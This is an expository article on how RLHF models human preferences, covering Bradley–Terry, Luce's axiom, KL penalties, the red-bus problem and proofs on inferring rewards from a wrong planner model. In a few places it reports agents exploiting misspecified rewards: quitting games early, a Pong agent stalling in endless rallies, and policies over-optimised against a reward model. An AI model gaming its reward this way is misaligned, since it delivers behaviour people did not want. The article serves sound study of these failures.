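# Models of human preference in reinforcement learning from human feedback

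## How RLHF turns human comparisons into a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, though it began with simulated robots and video games. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numbers that depend on how well it did, and adjusts itself to get higher ones. A programmer normally has to write the rule that determines these numbers, called the reward function. RLHF instead estimates this function from human judgments, most often about which of two outputs is better.

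Writing a reward function by hand works well enough for an arcade game that keeps score, but it tends to go badly elsewhere. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should learn to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings, but nobody knows which function, and a rough approximation often rewards behaviour nobody wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists real cases, including agents that learned to quit a game early because staying in it risked negative reward. A reward for answering a question helpfully is even harder to write, because there are no sensor readings to base it on.

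People can often recognise what they can't define. Developers do train on demonstrations, but nobody can demonstrate how a robot with many non-human joints should move, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. People could also score outputs out of ten, but Christiano's team found that they gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had the same difficulty with scoring text. RLHF therefore usually trains on comparisons.

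### One comparison, from the annotator to the policy

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks how to answer a professor's email about a delayed assignment. Response A apologises, offers an explanation and promises a new date. Response B recommends saying you were busy, since professors have to deal with it. An annotator (a person who judges a system's outputs to produce training data) reads both and picks A.

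Each comparison adds one record to the training data, containing the prompt, the chosen response, and the rejected response. The record includes no reason for the choice and usually no measure of how strong the preference was. Some interfaces ask how much better the chosen response is, for instance on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers have commonly reduced the answer to a binary signal before training. The choice is also purely relative, so the annotator may have chosen the less wrong of two wrong responses.

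Many thousands of such records go into training a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. It is usually a copy of the language model itself with the last layer, which predicts the next word, swapped for one that produces a score. The scores should come out so that they account for the annotators' choices, and this requires an assumption about how scores and choices hang together. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

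P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

P(A preferred to B) is the probability that the annotator picks A. r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, given the prompt. exp(z) is e raised to the power z. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the annotator picks the response with the higher reward.

Suppose A has reward 2 and B has reward 1. With β = 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), so the annotator picks A, the better response, about 73% of the time. With β = 2, this rises to about 88%. At β = 0, the annotator picks each response half the time, and as β grows, the probability of picking A approaches 1.

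Adding 5 to both rewards makes them 7 and 6, but the difference is still 1, so every probability stays the same. Comparisons can therefore teach a reward model only the differences between rewards, and the zero point is arbitrary. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets it by shifting the scores so that answers written by annotators average zero. Comparisons don't determine β either. Rewards of 2 and 1 with β = 2 predict the same choices as rewards of 4 and 2 with β = 1, so no number of comparisons can distinguish a more reliable annotator from a wider spread of rewards. Most RLHF papers set β to 1 and leave it out of the formula.

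Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the reward model's current scores fit the data. For each record the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the choice the annotator actually made:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(−β(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

The training procedure averages this loss over all the records and adjusts the network to lower the average. In the earlier example, with scores of 2 for A and 1 for B and β = 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A, as the scores predicted, and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap between the two scores is proportional to the probability the formula gave the rejected option. Training therefore widens the gap with a gradient of size 0.27 if the annotator picked A, and narrows it with a gradient of size 0.73 if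 the annotator picked B.

If annotators pick the A-like response in 73 of 100 similar pairs, the 73 pushes of 0.27 that widen the reward gap balance the 27 pushes of 0.73 that narrow it, and the gap settles at 1. Training thus converts how often annotators choose a response into a difference between rewards, but the size of that difference depends on the formula. A developer who assumed β = 2 would infer a gap of 0.5 from the same 73%.

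Developers then use the reward model to train the policy, which is the language model treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable. Too much of this training can produce responses that people like less. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a series of policies against one reward model, optimizing each more strongly than the last, and had annotators judge the summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, annotators liked them less than the reward model predicted, and at the extreme the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

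The standard remedy is a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The policy is trained to maximise

average of [ r(x, y) − λ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

where x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy itself has written, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to that response, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model gave it before this stage of training began. λ sets how heavily drift counts. (The papers mostly write β for this weight too. It has nothing to do with the β that describes the annotator.) If the policy has become ten times as likely as the original to write some response, the logarithm is 2.3, and with λ = 0.1 the response loses 0.23 of its reward. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution has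 moved from another, which is why the literature speaks of a "KL penalty".

Stiennon and colleagues included the KL penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues asked annotators to judge only the style of a passage, and relied on the penalty to keep the passage coherent and on topic.

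For this objective the best possible policy has a simple form, which Ziegler and colleagues also used. The probability of each response is proportional to

π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / λ)

Adding 5 to every reward again changes nothing, but the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter. Suppose the original model was equally likely to write A and B, and λ = 0.5. A reward gap of 1 makes A about 7.4 times as likely as B, while a gap of 0.5 makes it about 2.7 times as likely. Both gaps came from the same 73%, under the two different assumptions about β. If a wrong β stretches every gap by the same factor, the error is fairly harmless because a developer can correct for it by changing λ. But changing λ can't correct a preference model that stretches some gaps and shrinks others.

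### From simulated robots to language models

Two research groups independently proposed learning from pairwise preferences in reinforcement learning in 2011, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. The modern method dates from 2017, when Christiano and colleagues made it work with deep neural networks. Their annotators watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, then marked one clip as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. The team counted a tie as half a preference for each clip and discarded incomparable pairs. The policy kept training against the current reward model while annotators compared new clips of its behaviour. When the team instead collected all the comparisons at the start, some agents learned strange behaviour. One Pong agent, for example, learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless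 rallies.

The formula was Bradley–Terry, with the reward of a clip defined as its partial return, the sum of the predicted rewards at each moment in it. As the paper acknowledges in a footnote, a plain sum assumes that the annotator doesn't care when in the clip the good moments come. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this family of methods, states the broader assumption that the annotator chooses randomly, with the probabilities given by Bradley–Terry. It also warns that inference could be poor when the annotator's actual irrationality is unknown.

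Christiano and colleagues modified the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that the annotator answers uniformly at random 10% of the time. Under the plain formula, mistakes become very rare as the gap in reward grows. At a gap of 10 (with β = 1), the annotator should pick the worse clip about once in 22,000 tries, but people misclick and lose attention more often than that, however easy the question. With the 10% allowance, the predicted chance of picking the worse clip never falls below 5%. One mistake on that easy pair then gives the reward model a loss of about 3. The plain formula would give a loss of about 10, and training would shift the scores a long way to fit a single misclick. The change is small, but it was an early sign that the form of the formula is a modelling choice. The losses printed in the language-model papers by Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. leave the allowance out.

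On a set of simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons brought the agents close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward function. One simulated robot learned to do backflips, for which no one had a reward function, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. Results on the Atari games were more mixed. In Qbert, agents trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected that short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

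Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2019. They showed annotators four continuations of a passage at a time, and extended the formula so that the probability of picking one is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four rewards. They used 5,000 such choices to train a model to write more vividly, and human judges preferred its descriptive passages to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarising went less well. A model trained on 60,000 human labels mostly copied whole sentences from the article, and annotators preferred these copies even to human-written summaries. The researchers guessed that annotators were looking for copied text as a quick way to check accuracy, and concluded that they were judging something other than the quality the researchers had hoped to teach.

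A year later, Stiennon and colleagues tried to reduce that mismatch by training their annotators closely and tracking how often they agreed with the researchers. The annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The team collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger but trained only on demonstrations, the figure was 43%.

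Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to general requests to produce InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote model answers for a first round of training, then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, and each pair entered the loss above. Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. These preferences came from what the paper calls "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". Even within the group, two annotators agreed on a pair only about 73% of the time. Bradley–Terry can represent such disagreement only as a small difference in reward between the two responses, whatever its cause.

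Later methods have changed much of this process. Direct preference optimization, for example, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it keeps the same Bradley–Terry formula. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) treats the choice of preference model as separate from how a method limits drift.

RLHF requires an assumption about how people choose between two options. An annotator's click records only that A beat B, but a loss has to measure how badly a candidate reward function fits that click. That measure depends on how likely a person with those rewards would have been to choose A, so the loss can't be defined without a formula for that probability. Every version of RLHF therefore depends on an answer, if only by default, to the questions of which formula describes people well enough and how much harm the wrong one does.

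## What the standard preference model claims and where it came from

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley–Terry formula in 1929 to estimate the "playing strengths" of competitors, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had published a close relative in 1927. All of them wanted to assign each item a single number, using data in which comparing the same pair did not always give the same result. Annotators produce such data too, but applying a tournament formula to a person reading two answers requires further argument. The two classical arguments start from different assumptions about the person.

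### Two derivations of the formula

Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, published his derivation in 1959. *Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* (2023) gives the example of psychologists asking a panel to rank seven shades of red by brightness. The same person can give a slightly different ranking on another day. Luce imposed one condition on such choices, called the choice axiom, which says that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. If someone picks tea twice as often as coffee when a café sells only those two, that ratio should hold when the café adds juice, though they may pick both tea and coffee less often.

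The formula follows in a few steps. Choose any option C as a yardstick, and let v(A) be the odds of picking A over C, so that v(A) = 3 means three picks of A for every pick of C. Define v(B) the same way. When all three options are on offer, the axiom preserves those odds. The probability of A is then v(A) times that of C, the probability of B is v(B) times that of C, and so A is v(A)/v(B) times as probable as B. Take C away, and the axiom preserves that ratio as well, which gives

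P(A preferred to B) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B))

If no choice is ever completely certain, each v is a positive number and can be written as exp(r) for some r. Substituting exp(r) for v gives Bradley–Terry with β = 1. This substitution only relabels v, but the exponential becomes a real assumption when r is also used in other ways. For instance, Christiano and colleagues summed r over the moments of a clip, which is equivalent to multiplying the v's of those moments. Luce's axiom gives no reason to think that people combine moments this way.

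Economists often use random utility instead. On this account a person always picks the option that seems best at that moment, but how good an option seems is its reward plus a random disturbance, drawn afresh and independently for each option. The disturbance follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−exp(−t)). To find how often A wins, take each value t that A might seem to have, multiply its probability density by the chance that B seems worse than t, and add up the results:

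P(A preferred to B) = ∫ exp(r(A) − t) · exp(−(exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) · exp(−t)) dt = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula. The same argument works for any number of options and gives the four-way formula that Ziegler and colleagues used. The formula is the same whether the disturbance represents one person's wavering or differences in taste between people. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a related reward model that treats quality as uncertain, and recovers Bradley–Terry from it under specific assumptions about the distributions.

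The formula depends on the noise distribution, and Thurstone used the normal distribution, or bell curve. If Thurstone's model and Bradley–Terry both predict that people choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time at a reward gap of 1, their predictions at a gap of 2 agree to within about a percentage point. At a gap of 5, Bradley–Terry predicts a mistake about once in 150 choices, and Thurstone's model about once in 1,000. The choice of noise distribution therefore matters mostly for easy comparisons, where the reward gap is large.

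### Utility from gambles and utility from inconsistency

In both derivations the reward comes from how often people contradict themselves. Decision theory has a better-known way of turning preferences into numbers, which has nothing to do with inconsistency. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered a person who compares gambles, and put four conditions on those comparisons:

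- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers L to M and M to N also prefers L to N.
- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: if L is better than M, then a 30% chance of L and a 70% chance of N is better than a 30% chance of M and a 70% chance of N. The same holds for any N and any split that leaves L and M some chance.

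Their theorem states that anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising the average of some utility function, and that this function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. Philosophers dispute whether a rational person has to meet them. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the theorem as what permits a designer, in theory, to build a reward function from preferences. But the theorem covers choices between gambles by a person who makes no mistakes, and RLHF data usually involve no gambles and contain many mistakes.

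The two kinds of utility can differ even for one person and three sums of money. Suppose she finds £50 for certain exactly as good as a 70% chance of £100. On a scale where nothing has utility 0 and £100 has utility 1, £50 has a utility of 0.7. Suppose also that when she chooses between two certain sums, she takes the smaller one by mistake once in 1,000 choices, whether the pair is £100 and £50 or £50 and nothing. The Bradley–Terry model converts this error rate into a reward gap of about 6.9 for each pair, which puts £50 halfway between nothing and £100, at 0.5. Both values are correct, because the first measures her attitude to risk and the second measures how often she chooses by mistake.

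Economists who study risky choices can estimate how people value gambles separately from how consistently they choose. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) first defines the value of a gamble, then adds Luce's rule with its own precision parameter, which plays the same role as β. Standard RLHF uses a single score for both. The reward model learns its scores from choice frequencies, and the policy is then trained to maximise the *average* score, as though the scores were utilities for gambles. Neither Luce's axiom nor random utility justifies treating them that way. In the money example, a policy that paid £100 half the time and nothing otherwise would score the same as one that always paid £50, although this person would need a 70% chance of the £100 to give up a certain £50.

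### How robots came to read behaviour as choice

The formula entered AI partly through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from watching someone act. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir assumed that a demonstrator picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value, and used Bayes' rule to infer which reward functions could explain the behaviour. A year later, Ziebart and colleagues applied the exponential to whole paths. They derived it by finding the distribution with maximum entropy (the one that assumes the least) that still matched the demonstrations on average. Roboticists call this model of choice Boltzmann rationality, after the physicist whose formula gives the probabilities of the states of a gas. Lambert and colleagues remark that RLHF papers rarely mention this work, and attribute the omission to RLHF having developed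 through engineering.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the assumption to nearly everything a person might do around a robot. Their recipe needs a set of options that the person chose from, which may be implicit, and a "grounding" that converts each option into robot behaviour, because only the robot's behaviour has a reward. The probability of choosing option c is then

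P(c) = exp(β r(behaviour for c)) / sum of exp(β r(behaviour for c′)) over all options c′

A comparison fits the model directly because the options are the two clips, and each clip is already robot behaviour. For a demonstration, the options are all the paths the person could have shown. For a physical correction, the options are all the ways the person could have pushed the robot, and the grounding maps each push to the path it would produce. Even the state of a room can count as a choice. For example, if shoes are lined up by the door, somebody probably wanted them there.

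The off switch shows how much a robot can learn this way. A person can press it, which grounds to "stop here and stay still", or do nothing, which grounds to whatever the robot was about to do. Suppose stopping has reward 0, β is 1, and the robot considers it equally likely that carrying on has reward 3 or −3. A person would press the switch about 5% of the time if the reward were 3 and 95% of the time if it were −3, so after a press the robot should hold odds of about 20 to 1 that carrying on was bad.

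Jeon and colleagues also give a new derivation of the exponential, as the maximum-entropy distribution for someone who settles for a choice that is, on average, within a certain distance of the best one. A larger distance means a lower β. They admit that implicit options are risky because nobody observes them. If the person in the example did not know there was an off switch, her inaction did not signal approval, but a robot using this formula would treat it as approval.

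### The claims inside the formula

A developer who fits Bradley–Terry to a pile of labels and trains on the result is relying on at least six separate claims.

- A utility exists. Every response to a prompt has one number for the annotator, even when one response is kinder and the other more accurate. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, describes this as, at best, squeezing many dimensions into one.
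- It is stable. The same r applies to the first comparison of the day and to the four-hundredth. Lambert and colleagues doubt this, because labelling many examples in a row can itself shift what people prefer.
- It is shared. Everyone's labels go into one loss with one r.
- The annotator sees what matters. The reward belongs to the whole response, including the false claim in the last paragraph that nobody had time to check.
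- Errors depend only on reward differences. Two haikus and two forty-page contracts should produce the same rate of mistakes if the gap in reward is the same.
- The interface does not matter. The formula has no term for which response came first, how the screen looked or what exactly the question was.

The standard preference model's claims can fail separately, and a failure doesn't always produce a bad fit. If all annotators always fail to notice that the same claim is false, Bradley–Terry may fit their choices perfectly, and the reward model will learn to reward the claim.

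Lambert and colleagues give a longer list, which separates "assumptions", which come from academic theory, from "presumptions", which are habits of practice. One assumption is that "any and all preferences and goals can be quantified and measured", and one presumption is that pairwise preferences can serve as a basis for human values. They trace the ideas from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 through Bentham's calculus of pleasures to control theory, where engineers optimised things like energy consumption and could define success exactly. They object that RLHF took optimisation methods from such problems and applied them to language, where rewards are neither fixed nor clearly defined.

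Some of these claims can be tested with three responses. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, which is odds of 2.7 to 1 in each case. Under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply, so annotators should prefer A to C by 7.3 to 1, or 88% of the time. Thurstone's model, which assumes normal noise, predicts 89%. Bradley–Terry with the allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues added predicts about 86%. Distinguishing these predictions would take thousands of judgments.

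Larger departures from the Bradley–Terry prediction would count against a wider class of models. Fang and colleagues describe strong stochastic transitivity, a property shared by the whole family of models in which the choice depends on the difference between two utilities. In this example, it requires only that A beat C at least 73% of the time. A result of 80% would therefore count against Bradley–Terry but not against the idea of a single utility, while a result of 60% would count against the whole family. Below 50%, the preferences would form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and no set of scores could reproduce them. Bradley–Terry could fail in many ways, because it has to fit the probabilities for all 45 pairs of ten responses with only nine free parameters.

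### Options that are nearly the same

The weakest point of Luce's derivation is the axiom itself. It is a version of a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and *Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* mentions the "widespread dissatisfaction" with it. In the standard counterexample, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The company then adds a blue bus on the same route, identical except for its color. Under Luce's axiom the odds between car and red bus must stay even, and since the two buses are equally good, the commuter should choose each of the three options a third of the time. A sensible forecast is that the commuter still drives half the time and splits the other half between the buses.

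Robots face an extreme version of this, because the space of possible paths is continuous and every path has countless near-copies. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a correction that divides each path's weight by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(path) is proportional to exp(r(path)) / (sum of the path's similarity to every path on offer, itself included)

Similarity is highest for paths with identical features and decreases as their features get further apart. Three near-copies each have similarities that sum to about 3, so together they get the weight of a single path. When no two paths resemble each other, the formula reduces to the Boltzmann model.

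The researchers tested LESS on people who had to choose a route around an obstacle on a grid. With one route on the left and its mirror image on the right, 47.5% chose left. Another group saw the same two routes plus two more on the right, similar to the one already there. The Boltzmann model predicted that the share choosing left would fall to 23%, while LESS predicted that it would stay at 47.5%. The actual share was 41%, which was significantly different, statistically, from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. The second group had only 37 people, though, so the result is decent evidence that similar options don't each attract a full share of choices, but weak evidence for the particular correction in LESS.

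Language has the same problem, since there are many ways to write nearly the same answer. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can make a reward model score the less preferred answers higher. The experiment used one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, with short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, prompted so that it favoured the informative answers about 70% of the time. The reward model almost always scored the informative answers higher when each training query contained one answer of each kind. But when each query contained one short answer and three informative ones, it tended to score the short answers higher, and did worse than chance at predicting choices between two answers.

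People's preferences had not changed. In the four-way queries they still chose an informative answer 70% of the time, but those choices were split among three informative answers, about 23% each, while the single short answer got 30%. A formula that assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives can fit these shares only by giving the short answer a higher reward than each informative one.

This example used one question and simulated annotators, and Xu and colleagues say the flaw is "not pronounced" in the usual procedure, which trains on pairs. When annotators compare only two answers, no third answer can split the vote. Xu and colleagues suggest breaking larger choices into pairs, which may be more robust. Ouyang and colleagues had already split their rankings into pairs, but Ziegler and colleagues collected four-way choices, a format vulnerable to the flaw.

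### Whether the formula has to be true

RLHF may not need a correct account of human choice. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) contrasts econometricians, who treat a model as a set of restrictions that data could refute, with reinforcement learning researchers, who treat it as a simulator to run. On the second view, the Bradley–Terry model is acceptable if training with it produces good policies.

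*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward is enough. The paper calls this property order consistency, shows that Bradley–Terry has it, and proposes an alternative that also has it and works with ordinary binary classifiers. It compares the approaches in more than 12,000 experimental setups.

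The order of the rewards is enough if the system writes several candidate answers and a reward model picks the best one, because any increasing transformation of the rewards leads to the same pick. The penalised training described earlier also depends on the differences between rewards. If the original model was equally likely to write each of three answers and λ = 1, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 lead the trained policy to give the best answer 67% of the time. Rewards of 0, 1 and 10, which put the answers in the same order, raise that to more than 99.9%. In Xu and colleagues' four-way queries, even the order was wrong.

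In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) drop the idea that the fitted number has to be a utility. They suppose that an annotator has an implicit probability distribution over responses and prefers A to B with probability p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)), which is Luce's rule with p in place of v. They prove that, with unlimited data covering every pair, the standard loss is lowest when exp(r) is proportional to p. Training a reward model therefore estimates that distribution. In a simulation with about 33,000 comparisons, a small network recovered a distribution with two humps of different widths.

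On this view, a developer could skip reward maximisation and train the policy to copy p. Xu and colleagues found a problem with a method of this kind, even when it learns only from pairs. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea and 40% prefer another, and the popular idea can be phrased in 10 ways and the other in 100. Each phrasing of the popular idea gets 1.5 times the probability of each phrasing of the other, so the popular idea appears in only 15 out of 115 responses, or 13%. They suggest that this would favour long answers, since a longer message has more equivalent phrasings. The density view therefore avoids the claim that r is a utility, but it still relies on Luce's axiom.

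Some of the disagreement over the formula comes from people using it for different purposes. Dumoulin and colleagues treat it descriptively, as a prediction of what people will choose, and call the right model of annotators "essentially an empirical question". On that reading, the 88% check and the route experiment are fair tests of the formula. Read normatively, the formula describes how people would ideally judge, and departures from it are errors that fitting should average out. Transitivity has some appeal as an ideal, but independence of irrelevant alternatives has much less, because the commuter who ignores the colour of the bus isn't making a mistake.

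A developer can also take the formula prescriptively, as a target, and try to get annotators to judge as it requires. Stiennon and colleagues took a step in this direction by training their annotators closely. If annotators preferred A to C only 60% of the time when the formula requires 88%, the developer would keep the formula and rewrite the annotators' instructions or redesign the screen they use.

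## Proofs about inferring one person's reward from a wrong model

A person's behaviour depends on what they want and on how well they pursue it, and an observer sees only the combined result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observation can separate the two, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. The observer has to explain this behaviour with a reward function and a "planner", which is any rule, however irrational, that turns a reward function into behaviour.

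Suppose a man can take the stairs or the lift, and always takes the stairs. He may be rational, meaning he picks the action with the higher reward, and have reward 1 for the stairs and 0 for the lift. Or he may be anti-rational, meaning he picks the action with the lower reward, and have reward −1 for the stairs and 0 for the lift. More observation can't distinguish these explanations. If he takes the lift when carrying shopping, then on those days the lift has the higher reward if he is rational and the lower reward if he is anti-rational. The same ambiguity exists for any planner p and any reward R. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative. Then −p with reward −R behaves exactly as p does with reward R.

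Every reward function fits the man's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's whole proof is that a planner that ignores rewards and always takes the stairs is compatible with any reward, including one on which the man would love the lift. They combine this with a theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever a system does on the man's behalf, some reward that his behaviour can't rule out makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

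The Bradley–Terry model has the same symmetry. Rewards of −2 and −1 with β = −1 predict the same choices as rewards of 2 and 1 with β = 1. Developers rule out the negative β by assuming that annotators tend to pick what they prefer, which is a safe assumption, though no amount of choice data could confirm it.

### Simplicity and shared assumptions

When several explanations fit the same behavior, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. Flipping the signs of both adds only a few characters to the program, so the explanation that the man likes the stairs is about as simple as the explanation that he hates them and is anti-rational.

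Simplicity also favours explanations that nobody would accept. In one, the man wants nothing and acts from pure habit. In another, whatever he does has reward 1, so he never makes a mistake. Each can be written as a program containing only a description of his behaviour and a few extra lines. Any correct explanation must also contain that description, so it cannot be much shorter.

A realistic explanation is probably more complex than the silly ones, as Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that counts this as a bias has to record how large the bias is in each case. Behaviour alone doesn't determine that size, since people disagree about what is irrational, and the same person may change their mind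 after hearing an argument.

They don't prove this step, which is the weakest in the argument. The shortest program that predicts a person might well compute what she wants and how she plans. If so, the realistic explanation would be about as short as the others. Even then, simplicity wouldn't single it out, and the explanation with the reward's sign flipped would still be possible.

People still infer each other's wishes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they didn't learn these assumptions from observation. In their poker example, Alice holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money, and think from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats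 hers. Her call fits both rewards, even though they are exact opposites. Most people would try to find out which one she has by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but that requires assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions of this kind would let a system infer the rest from data. They mention one promising start, a method that begins with a Boltzmann planner and adapts it to fit an agent with systematic biases.

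### What the learner settles on

Most methods assume far more than that. They fix the planner in advance, usually as the Boltzmann model, and infer only the reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how far the assumed planner can differ from the real one before the inferred reward goes wrong. They suppose that the learner has unlimited data and settles on a reward that would produce the observed behaviour if its assumed model were true:

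assumed model(learned reward) = actual model(true reward)

When the two models differ, the learned reward has to compensate for the difference. The assumed model is robust to the error if every learned reward that solves this equation is equivalent to the true one.

The inferred reward doesn't have to equal the person's true reward, because doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change how policies rank. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires both rewards to have the same best policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The stronger standard matters because training seldom finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

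Suppose a driver can take three routes with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. He takes the best route 60% of the time, the middle one 10% and the worst one 30%, perhaps out of habit. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model with β = 1 sets the difference in reward between two routes to the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies, so it infers rewards of 1.8, 0 and 1.1. The learned reward is still highest for the best route, but it is higher for the worst route than for the middle one. If roadworks close the best route, a system that maximises the learned reward will send him down the worst.

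In general, under the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model is robust to any behaviour in which every action has some chance and the best actions are the most frequent, whatever pattern the other mistakes follow. Under the stronger standard, it is robust only to a wrong β. Even a learner that ranks the three routes correctly can fail this standard, because it can misrank policies that choose between routes at random. If the driver takes the best, middle and worst routes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the learned rewards are 1.8, 1.1 and 0. The learned rewards then rate the middle route at 1.1 and a coin toss between the best and worst routes at 0.9, although the two are equally good under the true rewards.

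The assumption of perfect optimality tolerates no error under either standard. A learner that makes this assumption takes the observed actions to be the best ones, so any slip by the person changes which actions it treats as best. The maximum-entropy model, which assumes that people maximise reward while keeping their actions as random as they can, has an intermediate tolerance for error. Under the stronger standard, it tolerates only a wrong weight on the randomness.

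### Wrong discount rates and wrong dynamics

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount rate, even under the weaker standard. The discount rate is the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. Suppose a woman can go straight home, which has reward 1, or go by way of a friend's house, with reward 0 for each leg of the trip. Her discount rate is 0.9, but the learner assumes 0.8. Suppose the learner infers the same reward for going straight home, but −16 for the leg to the friend's house and 20 for the leg from there to her home. At 0.8, the detour is worth −16 + 0.8 × 20 = 0, the same as under her true rewards, so the inferred reward function predicts her behaviour perfectly. At her real discount rate, the detour is worth −16 + 0.9 × 20 = 2, so a system that maximised the inferred reward at that rate would take her to the friend's house.

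Researchers call this kind of change, in which earlier and later rewards offset each other, potential shaping. It never affects which policy is better if everyone uses the same discount rate.

False beliefs about what actions lead to (wrong dynamics) cause similar trouble. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid, on which a person who steps right is equally likely to land straight to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. Stepping right earns an average reward of 1 if every landing gives 1, and also if the straight landing gives −1 and each diagonal one gives 2. Moves to the left have the same rewards with the signs reversed. The two reward functions lead to identical behaviour on the slippery grid, but if steps always go where the person aims, the first favours stepping right and the second favours stepping left. So when a person wrongly believes that the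 grid is slippery, the learner can't tell from her behaviour which reward function she has, and whatever it infers will be wrong for one of the two.

In 2023 Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount rate or nearly correct dynamics would give a nearly correct reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this isn't guaranteed. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are largely unrelated and have a distance close to 0.5. If either the assumed discount rate or the assumed dynamics differ at all from the real ones, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true reward.

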